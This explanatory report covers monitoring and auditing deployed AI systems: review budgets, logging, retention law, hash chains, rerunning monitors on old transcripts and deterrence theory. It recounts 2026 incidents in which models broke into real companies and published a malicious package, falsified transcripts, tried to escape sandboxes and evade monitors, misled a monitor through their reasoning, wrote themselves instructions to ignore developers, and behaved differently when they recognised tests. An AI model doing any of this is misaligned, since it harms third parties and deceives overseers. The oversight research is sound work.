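Assigning every review to A, the worst domain, wastes the later reviews, which bring little further gain. Splitting reviews equally gives C far more than its small loss justifies.

Nobody knows the losses this precisely, especially for events that have never happened. If the operator wants to minimise the average loss, uncertainty changes the plan only when it changes the average. Suppose the loss in A is equally likely to be 20 or 180. The average is still 100, and the best plan is still 449, 130 and 21.

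However, it would help to find out the true loss before dividing the reviews. If the loss were 20, the operator should move more than half of A's reviews to B and C. If it were 180, A should get about 515 reviews and C none. Adjusting the plan this way would avert 4.4 more units a week on average, as much as 57 extra reviews would. So it could be worth using some reviewers' time to study how bad the harm in A would be.

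A small chance of catastrophe can change the plan much more. Suppose the loss for A is most likely 100 but has a 10% chance of being 1,000. The average rises to 190, and the best plan becomes about 520 reviews for A, 80 for B and none for C. An operator who used the most likely figure would give A about 70 too few reviews. An operator who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome would give A even more than 520.

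Errors in *a* may affect the plan less. If reviews in A were twice as effective as the operator thought, A should get 426 reviews instead of 449. But the total loss averted would rise from 83 to about 107, so a better monitor for A would be worth considerably more than a perfect estimate of the loss in A.

### Problems outside the chosen domains

The main objection to domain monitoring is that new problems may arise outside the chosen domains. The budget above is the best possible for three domains but provides nothing for a fourth that nobody thought of. Even a well-defined domain excludes some related misuse. Anthropic's hacking classifiers, for example, don't cover most fraud and scams or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though separate classifiers block some activities outside their scope.

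One answer is to reserve part of the budget for general review. If the operator sets aside 60 of the 600 reviews, the best division of the rest is 406, 122 and 12, which averts about 78 units a week instead of 83. If those 60 reviews would avert a quarter of the loss from unforeseen problems, they more than make up the five-unit difference once that loss exceeds about 20 units a week. The operator can't know that loss in advance, but it can record what the reserve finds and adjust its size.

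The operator should draw these reviews at random from all traffic, including what the domain monitors have cleared. If each review catches any problem in its session, 60 random reviews have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one session in 20, but only a 6% chance of finding one that affects one in 1,000. To find rarer problems, the operator needs a signal that doesn't depend on the session's subject.

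Anthropic has tried having Claude assess the safety of its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each of Claude's responses, to state whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

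On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Anthropic reports that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. That is better evidence that it can find unforeseen problems than the 78% figure, which measures agreement with another classifier and excludes harms that both miss. Even a 1% false positive rate leaves many false alarms for a later stage to remove.

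OpenAI's method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), looks for model failures without anyone having to specify which kinds to expect. It starts from the weak signal mentioned earlier, a worsening in the user's mood. When AI judges find this signal in a past ChatGPT conversation, they check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quote evidence for their conclusion. AI models then group the cases into common themes.

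Sheahan gives varied examples, most of which broke the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly told a user who had just felt a strong earthquake that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, it promised to work in the background and deliver results later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms and got one that deleted entire rows. All of these would have been hard to find by searching for a dangerous subject.

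Sheahan checked the method in two ways. First, the judges used conversations alone to recover differences between models that OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone and fewer untrue statements compared with GPT-4o. Second, newer judges did better than older ones on a test set with expert labels. GPT-5 beat o3, which beat o1, both in estimating how serious a failure was and in a score that combines recall and precision. But failures were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in normal use. Recovering known differences also doesn't show what share of unknown failures the judges find.

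The method also works only when the user is unhappy and their settings let OpenAI use the conversation to improve its models. People who get the harmful help they wanted have no reason to complain. The judges found one likely scam, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, but only because the user's messages sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The judges also review past conversations, so the user with the macro had lost data before the judges could find the fault. An agent that works alone for hours may produce no user reactions, so the reserve still has to include randomly chosen agent sessions.

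## Keeping records and choosing which to audit

Nobody can review a past session unless the operator has kept a record of it. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had broken into an outsider's computer in January. It could discover this only because the transcript still existed.

### What to record

A later audit needs more than the text of a conversation. The table lists the main records and their uses.

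| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, outputs and any written reasoning | Judging the task, the model's actions and the reasons it gave |
| Every tool call and its result, with the time | Putting events in order and measuring how long the harm took |
| Connections to other computers | Finding out which systems the agent really reached |
| Exact model version and settings | Rerunning the same model to test what caused its behaviour |
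| Which monitors ran, and what they flagged | Finding periods and settings that no monitor covered |
| Identifiers for the account, the task and any parent agent | Linking sessions that belong together |

Network records matter because a transcript can be wrong about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic eventually found four break-ins by its models. In all four, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left access open. An auditor who trusted the instructions would have skipped these runs, but a log of connections would have revealed the problem. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor a model's network activity during a test, along with its thinking and actions.

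Keeping the exact model version lets investigators run experiments on an old incident. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, took some action against it in about 69% of reruns. Adding a registration record for a long-established business made almost no difference (67%), but adding a notice that forbade access cut the rate to 23%. The model's behaviour therefore depended much more on signs of whether access was allowed than on signs that the target was real. Investigators could not have learned this from the transcript alone or by testing a different model.

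Records also need protection against alteration, including by the agents. Redwood Research found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code. The logging program calculates each new hash from the new record and the previous hash:

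hash of record n = H(record n, hash of record n − 1)

To hide a change to an old record in a hash chain, someone has to recalculate every later hash. If the operator sends the newest hash to an outside party each day, the recalculated chain won't match the hash that party holds. A hash chain can't detect a record that was false when the program stored it, so the logging program should run where the agents can't reach it.

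### How long to keep it

Storing text is cheap compared with reviewing it. If the hypothetical service with 10 million sessions a day keeps 20 kilobytes for each, six months of records take up about 36 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Agents' transcripts can be far longer, but they too cost much less to store than to read closely. Privacy and promises to customers are the main limits on retention.

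Companies therefore tend to keep their internal records much longer than their customers' data. In August, for instance, Anthropic could still read records of a test from January, but it keeps some business customers' data for only 30 days.

If an operator audits every *q* days and deletes records after *R* days, the share that still exists at the time of the audit is

share still available = min(1, R/q)

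If an operator deletes records after 30 days and audits once a quarter, only about a third of the quarter's records still exist at the time of the audit. The operator has to audit every month or accept that most records will be deleted before anyone reads them.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires that "high-risk" AI systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys (Annex I). After an amendment in 2026, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

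Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the purposes of these logs. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the product goes on sale, and let the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. A list of relevant events could meet these purposes while containing much less than a full transcript.

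Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and so must organisations that use the systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both have to keep only the logs under their control, and other laws, particularly those on personal data, take precedence over both rules.

Keeping records for six months would have been too short for the break-in of January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. The six-month rule would not have applied anyway, because hacking tests of AI models are not among the high-risk uses. An operator of agents should treat six months as a minimum and base its own period on how long its problems have taken to surface. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed six older incidents, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

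### The cost to privacy

Stored conversations contain medical questions, legal troubles and business plans, often with details about people who never used the service. The longer a company keeps them, the more a thief or a curious employee could find. Agents can expose user data too. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

Even test records can contain personal data. During its attack, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and retrieved their chat histories, so the transcript may now contain their messages even though the test involved no customers. Anthropic has published only the transcript of a different break-in and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations.

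Several measures reduce the privacy cost, but each also limits later audits or leaves some of the risk in place.

An operator can replace names and account numbers with codes and store the key separately. Reviewers can still link the sessions of one account, but they can often tell from the text who wrote it. The operator can also have automated monitors read the transcripts first, let people open only the flagged ones, and log each time someone does. This protects users from reviewers' idle curiosity but doesn't reduce the amount of data a thief could take.

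Deleting unflagged transcripts early removes much more data, but a better monitor might find problems in them that the old one missed. A compromise is to keep a random 1% of them for longer. The operator can then estimate how common a newly discovered problem used to be, but will almost certainly have deleted the record of any particular bad session. If the operator keeps only the monitors' results, it can count old flags but can't check whether they were right.

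An operator with both internal and customer traffic can reasonably keep complete internal records for a year or more and customers' records only briefly. It can keep a small random sample of the custom
records longer where contracts and the law allow it.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found such runs, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three break-ins by 24 July.

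All three happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers.

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs, it broke into the company's systems, took login details and got access to several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of code for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
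- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. They included the fourth break-in, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. The model tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a way onto the internet, took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

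Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan selected. The search found the four known break-ins again and no other case of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published these results on 9 September, according to The Next Web.

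Finding all four known cases is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search with a recall of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it ran the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar ones. Because the first stage looked for internet access, a clean result is little evidence that other kinds of harm are absent, such as a flaw that an agent plants in the company's own code.

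The four break-ins involved seven runs among 481 million transcripts, so a 1% random sample would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over.

### What the search achieved

The search came too late to prevent any of the break-ins. By the time Anthropic found them, its models had taken data and login details, and the malicious package had run on 15 systems. Monitoring during the tests could have helped, because Claude Mythos 5 settled on its plan at around action 67 of 1,881 and didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor would probably have had several hours to step in.

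But the search did let Anthropic warn the victims. It contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached by the end of the month had not noticed the attacks and could now start repairing the damage. Anthropic also stopped running tests in the faulty setup. It has since built a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

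Keeping the transcripts after the July announcement also let Anthropic correct its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it thought they were closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. For the September assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each tool call without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the attack itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on with the task.

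### Running a new monitor on old records

Anthropic also ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts to see if they would have caught the break-ins. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) shows in general terms why this is possible.

They treat a session as a sequence of steps p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, each consisting of an input to the AI system and its output. A rule *f* gives a verdict on any such sequence, for instance "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". A monitor is a program that calculates *f* for the session so far. A log auditor takes the finished record and calculates the verdict at every step:

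f′(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = (f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ))

An operator can therefore use any monitor to audit logs. The operator gives it the first step, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and collects the verdicts. Each time, the monitor receives exactly what it would have received during the session.

Suppose an agent must not ship a product before the customer's payment arrives. The record contains an order, then a shipment, then a payment. The log auditor's verdicts are "undecided", "violated" and "violated", so the problem began at the second step. A reviewer who looked only at the final state would see a paid and shipped order and nothing wrong.

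The record must contain everything the monitor needs. For example, a transcript doesn't include the activations that a probe needs, so the operator would have to recreate them by running the same version of the model over the old text.

Rereading the record from the start at every step also takes a lot of computation. For a transcript with 1,881 actions, the monitor would process about 1.8 million actions in total. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this by updating the rule after each step so that it contains only what the rest of the session must satisfy. For instance, once the payment has arrived, nothing remains to check.

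For some rules, no finite record can prove a violation. If an agent must "eventually" pay every valid invoice, an unpaid invoice doesn't prove a violation, however old it is, because the agent could still pay it. To make the rule auditable, it needs a payment deadline, and the operator must keep the records until after that deadline.

Alamdari and colleagues also found that AI models are poor at checking rules about the order of events. They tested agents on simulated truck deliveries, a cooking game and simple science experiments. AI judges became less accurate when there were more rules or when the relevant events were further apart, as they often are in a long transcript. Checking worked better when an AI model labelled the events and a logical procedure checked their order. Even small models used this way matched or outperformed leading models working alone. The method suits rules that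 an operator can state precisely, such as "no payment above $10,000 without a person's approval". It is much less suitable for judgements such as whether an agent was reckless.

When Anthropic reran its offline monitor, the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated. After Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions. But the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it caused. An operator should therefore store reasoning separately from actions and run the monitor both with and without it.

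A rerun can't show what would have happened after an alarm. Claude Code's classifier, which blocks dangerous actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. To learn what the models would do next, Anthropic had to restart them from the point of the block. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and the classifier blocked it again.

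### Which records to audit first

Most operators will have more old records than they can afford to search. The following order is a reasonable default.

1. **Records about to expire.** The operator should suspend their deletion if the law and its contracts allow this. If they don't, these records come first, provided they are worth auditing at all.
2. **Settings that resemble a known incident.** All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests from one partner. An incident at another company counts too, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic.
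3. **Domains where harm would be severe,** such as biological weapons.
4. **Periods when monitoring was off or broken,** such as the 11 months in which Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic.
5. **Archives that a better monitor can now read.**
6. **A random share of everything,** as a check on the other five choices.

When the categories compete, an operator can compare the expected gain from a day of work on each archive:

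gain per day = (q × r × V) / C

Here *q* is the chance that the archive contains an incident, *r* is the chance that the search finds it, *V* is the value of finding it, and *C* is the number of days the search takes. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Archive | q | r | V | C | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests from a partner whose setup failed | 20% | 70% | 50 | 5 | 1.4 |
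| Sessions from months when a weapons filter was off | 2% | 80% | 200 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Last year's coding sessions, with a better monitor | 10% | 60% | 20 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Customer chats that expire tomorrow | 1% | 70% | 40 | 1 | 0.3 |

The customer chats have the lowest gain per day, but they will be gone if the operator leaves them until last. Auditing them first delays the other three searches by a day. Those searches have a combined expected gain of 11.4 units, so the delay is worthwhile unless it reduces that gain by more than about 2.5%. A day's delay rarely matters for an archive that is already months old. It could matter if agents are still running in the faulty setup, so the operator should stop them before starting the audit, as Anthropic did.

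Random checks can also test whether a search covered everything it should have. Anthropic found its missed transcripts only because staff were gathering material for METR. It is more dependable to draw runs at random from a separate list, such as the log of all computing jobs, and check whether the search included each one. If the search missed 2% of runs, a draw of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one missed run. The check takes very little work because nobody has to read the 150 transcripts.

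### When to stop

A clean search lowers the chance that an archive contains an incident, but never to zero. If the chance was *q* before the search, and the search would find an incident with probability *r*, then afterwards

chance that an incident remains = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

Suppose an operator starts with a 10% chance that the archive contains an incident and scans all of it with a monitor that has 70% recall. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. A second clean scan with the same recall lowers it to 1%, but only if the two scans' errors are independent, meaning that the second scan is as likely to catch an incident the first one missed as any other. If the second scan would miss everything the first missed, the chance stays at 3%. If it would catch only 20% of what the first missed, the chance falls to 2.6%.

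Two scans can share an error when the same transcripts are missing from both. Anthropic's July search failed to find the January break-in because the transcript never reached the monitor, rather than because the monitor misjudged it. Reviewing the same 141,006 runs again with a perfect monitor would not have found it either.

The later search was more independent because it covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts and started with a simple scan for signs of internet access. But Claude still made the judgements in the second stage. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one monitor built on Claude, so a similar case could have misled this one too. Ideally, a second search should use both a new list of records and a different kind of reviewer.

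Another search is worthwhile if the chance of finding an incident, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds the cost of the search. The next table assumes that each search costs $50,000, an invented figure, and that all earlier searches found no incidents.

| Search | Chance that an incident remains | Chance that the search finds it | Worth it if finding the incident is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
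| First, 70% recall | 10% | 7% | $0.7 million |
| Second, independent errors | 3.2% | 2.3% | $2.2 million |
| Second, catches 20% of what the first missed | 3.2% | 0.6% | $7.8 million |
| Third, independent errors | 1.0% | 0.7% | $7.2 million |

For an incident worth $5 million, the operator should run a second search only if it differs enough from the first, and should not run a third.

Finding an incident is usually a reason to keep searching, because incidents cluster and the same faulty setup may have caused others. An operator should also reopen a finished audit when it gets a much better monitor, discovers records it had overlooked, or learns of a new kind of incident elsewhere.

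### When audits find too much

A successful audit can produce more cases than anyone can investigate. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from sandboxes and attempts to get around monitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

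The total includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it does not mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Running many tests also produces many incidents. In one set of adversarial tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts.

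Somebody still has to find the serious cases. METR's Hugging Face analysis cost $300 per transcript. At that rate, investigating 20,000 incidents with one transcript each would cost $6 million.

Grouping cases by cause reduces the work. For instance, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and Fried and Sabin list these as a single incident. Investigators can then start with the groups in which harm may be continuing or an outsider may not know about an attack, and sample the rest. If they review 300 random cases from the remaining 20,000 and correctly find that none is serious, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1%, or 200 serious cases.

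An operator with a review backlog can also stop adding to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were arising faster than staff could fix them. It stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and marked more than 10% of the environments for repair. Even so, reviewers mistook some of the monitors' flags for false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

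OpenAI has now set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents, separate from any legal duty to report them to governments. It aims to publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving outsiders generally take longer, although OpenAI may issue an initial notice earlier. Companies can warn victims before they finish investigating, since victims may need to change their passwords. Anthropic sent its first warnings three days after identifying the break-ins, more than six weeks before it published its full assessment.

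## Allowing for people and models that adapt to being watched

A sampling rate that works now may stop working if the people or agents under review respond to it. Some will behave better because they expect to be caught. Others will keep misbehaving in places the monitor doesn't read. The operator needs to know which to expect, because better behavior lets it read less, while evasion makes misconduct look rarer than it is.

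### When breaking the rules stops paying

Economists have modelled deterrence as a choice under risk since Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how much a society should spend on law enforcement and how severely it should punish offenders. Spending on police and courts helps determine the chance of catching and convicting an offender. According to the summary in the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, both crime and fighting it impose losses on society, so there is an optimal amount of crime at which the total loss is lowest.

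Suppose someone gains g from breaking a rule if nobody notices and loses f if the operator catches them. If the chance of detection is q, the average result of breaking the rule is (1 − q)g − qf. This falls to zero when

q = g / (g + f)

Above that point, breaking the rule leads to a loss on average. With g = 1 and f = 9, the point is a 10% chance of detection. A monitor with 80% recall has to read 12.5% of sessions to reach it, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1.

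A monitor that reads 12.5% of sessions would miss nine in ten violations if people committed them. It can still deter people, because they have to decide whether to break the rules before they know which sessions it will read.

The result depends heavily on the penalty and on recall. The table shows the share of sessions the operator must read when the gain is 1.

| Loss when caught | Detection chance needed | Share to read at 80% recall | At 40% recall | At 10% recall |
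|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 25% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 91% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

An employee who could lose a job over a violation may be near the top of the table, while a user who can replace a banned account within minutes is near the bottom. Even a monitor that reads everything with 80% recall won't deter that user, so the operator would do better to make the ban harder to escape, for example by verifying customers' identities.

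An operator may not be able to make up for a low chance of detection with a harsher penalty, though in theory this is always possible. Most studies of crime find that a higher chance of punishment deters people, but the evidence that harsher punishment deters them is weaker. People also act on how likely they think they are to be caught, which may be far from the real likelihood.

### Why the inspector has to randomise

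The formula treats q as fixed, but the operator chooses it, and both sides can try to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, the other party may be arranging the data. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants above all to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible.

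The only stable outcome in such a game is for both sides to act at random. If the operator reads everything a contractor does, the contractor behaves, and the reading begins to look like a waste of money. If the operator then stops reading, the contractor can again gain by cheating. In the stable outcome, the operator reads just often enough to leave the contractor indifferent between cheating and behaving (12.5% in the example), and the contractor cheats just often enough to make the reading worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $1 and catching a violation saves $500. At 80% recall, reviews break even when one session in 400 contains a violation.

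If the operator raises the penalty from 9 to 99, the contractor still cheats in one session in 400. The operator uses the harsher penalty to save money, cutting the reading rate from 12.5% to 1.25%. To reduce cheating, the operator has to commit to a reading rate slightly above the threshold and keep to it after a quiet year, when cutting the review budget is most tempting. It can announce the rate, since the rate is what deters people, as long as it keeps secret which sessions it selects.

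Whoever runs the checks should also be careful about revealing past ones. Suppose a reviewer has time to check a contractor's work in only one of two weeks, a check always catches cheating that week, and the contractor will cheat at most once. If the reviewer picks the week by coin toss and the contractor can't tell when the check happens, cheating in either week carries a 50% risk of being caught. If the contractor gains g = 1 unit from undetected cheating and loses f = 9 units when caught, cheating would lose it four units on average.

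Now suppose the contractor notices the check. If it comes in the first week, the contractor can safely cheat in the second. The reviewer's best strategy is to check the first week with a probability of 1/11 and otherwise check the second. Even then, the contractor can expect to gain about 0.09 units by cheating. The operator can avoid this problem by deciding at random, independently for each session, whether to check it, so that a check today doesn't help anyone predict whether there will be one tomorrow.

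### Audits of Danish taxpayers

Tax offices have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies, and two governments have let researchers run large experiments on it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it randomly chose people from both groups and sent them letters threatening an audit.

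Because the authority chose whom to audit at random, the audits gave a sound estimate of how much people were hiding, or at least how much an auditor could find. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the working-paper version, puts evasion at 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the authority, and at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reports. The second kind made up about 5% of all income but nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

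The audits and letters also changed behaviour, as the deterrence model predicts. People the authority had audited declared more self-reported income the following year. So did people who received a letter, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

The gap between 0.3% and 37% is much larger than any effect of the letters, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and letters, not the kind of income, and people who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways. Still, it is hard to hide a salary that the employer has already reported.

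In AI monitoring, an agent's summary of its own work is like self-reported income, and a log of network connections that the agent cannot alter is like the employer's report. A program can compare the two in every session using few resources. The effect of the warning letters should carry over best to employees and business customers, who can understand a warning and have something to lose. It should carry over much less well to anonymous users with disposable accounts, who have less to lose.

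### Inspections of Indian factories

The second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), had a less encouraging result. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, the research network that supported the study. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of these plants, and it had to assign the extra inspections at random instead of choosing which plants to inspect.

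Under the programme, plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, as Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper. But the plants complied only slightly more, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

The main reason seems to be that the regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from simulations using a model fitted to the data, because the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of inspection.

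Weak penalties were probably part of the problem too. In their 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues used records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator to estimate what regulation cost the plants. Nearly all the cost fell on extreme polluters, so a plant moderately over the limit could expect a citation and little else. In the formula, f was close to zero for most plants, and doubling q has no effect when the threshold is near 100%.

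So the Danish and Indian results are consistent. Random checks deter people when getting caught has consequences, but they are a poor way to find the worst offenders if the inspector has useful information about who those offenders are. For AI monitoring, this supports combining a filter with a random sample.

The factor of three shouldn't be applied to AI, because a factory stays where it is and builds up a record over years, while an AI account may be an hour old. Duflo and colleagues say that even the Gujarat regulator had poor information, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The plants the regulator rarely visited could have been dirtier than it thought, and it would never have learned this from the inspections it chose to make.

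### Moving to where nobody looks

A user can switch to another product in seconds to avoid monitoring, whereas a factory can't easily move to avoid an inspector. Suppose two products have equal traffic, and the people misusing them gain g = 1 from misuse and lose f = 9 if caught. If the operator reads 26% of one product's traffic and none of the other's, that is enough to deter misuse in the first. But if those people all move to the second, total misuse is unchanged and the flags fall to zero. Reading 13% of each product's traffic takes the same effort and deters misuse in both.

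So for people who can move freely, deterrence depends on the least-watched place they can reach. The internal rates Anthropic reported in August 2026 show how uneven deterrence can be. At 80% recall, reading 25% of high-impact tool calls deters anyone who, if caught, would lose more than four times what they stand to gain. In traffic read at 0.2%, the loss would have to be more than 620 times the gain. The lower rate may still be useful for measurement, but it will deter hardly anyone.

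Moving to another system to avoid monitoring usually has some drawback for the user. A user blocked by one company may turn to a model with published weights, which no one monitors centrally. If that model is less capable, the block has still reduced the harm, though by less than the company would estimate from its own figures. To detect movement between its own products, an operator has to compare random samples from all of them before and after it tightens monitoring on one, because a fall in flags from that product could mean either that misuse has stopped or that it has moved.

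People and models that can study a monitor may learn to evade it, which is a reason to restrict access to its exact rules.

### Can monitoring deter a model?

Deterrence works only if the party being monitored expects to be caught and cares about the consequences. People usually meet both conditions, but the evidence on whether AI models do is mixed.

There is good evidence that models sometimes reason about being watched. In March 2026, OpenAI described "metagaming", in which a model reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. OpenAI studied a stretch of o3's training that aimed only to improve capabilities and did not train the model on alignment tests. Judging by its written reasoning, the model recognised alignment tests as such in 2% of samples at the start of this stretch and 20.6% at the end.

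Some of the model's reasoning looks very much like deterrence. In one test, it was instructed not to use code for its intermediate calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code run, and decided to obey.

The consequences of a score also seem to affect a model's choices, at least in some tests. In one test, the model learned either that a high score would block its deployment or that a low score would. Signs of test awareness increased during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. In that version, misaligned actions also rose from 1.7% of samples at the end of the capabilities training to 10.8% in the released o3, and OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment were at least part of the motive. An operator that threatens to withdraw a model could similarly give it a reason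 to hide its ability.

The same experiments also give reason to doubt that awareness of oversight reliably deters the model. If it did, the rate of misaligned actions should have fallen as recognition of tests rose tenfold, but the rate went up and down with no significant net change. A model can also realise that it is in a test and still misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI often couldn't tell from the written reasoning why the model had acted badly.

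It is also unclear what f would be for a model. A model has no job to lose, and nobody has established that retraining or shutdown deters it the way a fine deters a taxpayer. Merely blocking an action may not deter it either, since Claude Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a classifier had stopped it. Many serious incidents also don't look like calculated risks. Mythos 5 broke into real systems while reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't think it is breaking a rule.

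In ordinary use, models rarely write about oversight. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns from public traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. But these figures cover only what models write down. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

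On this evidence, an operator shouldn't lower its sampling rate in the hope of deterring a model. It should instead take seriously the possibility that a model may behave well mainly where it thinks someone is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data, concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions, and behaves worse as a result. Unmonitored traffic would then contain a disproportionate share of the bad behavior. Suppose the monitored 90% of traffic has one bad session in 10,000 and the unmonitored 10% has ten in 10,000. The overall rate is then 1.9 in 10,000, almost double the monitored rate, and more than half of the bad sessions are in the unmonitored traffic.

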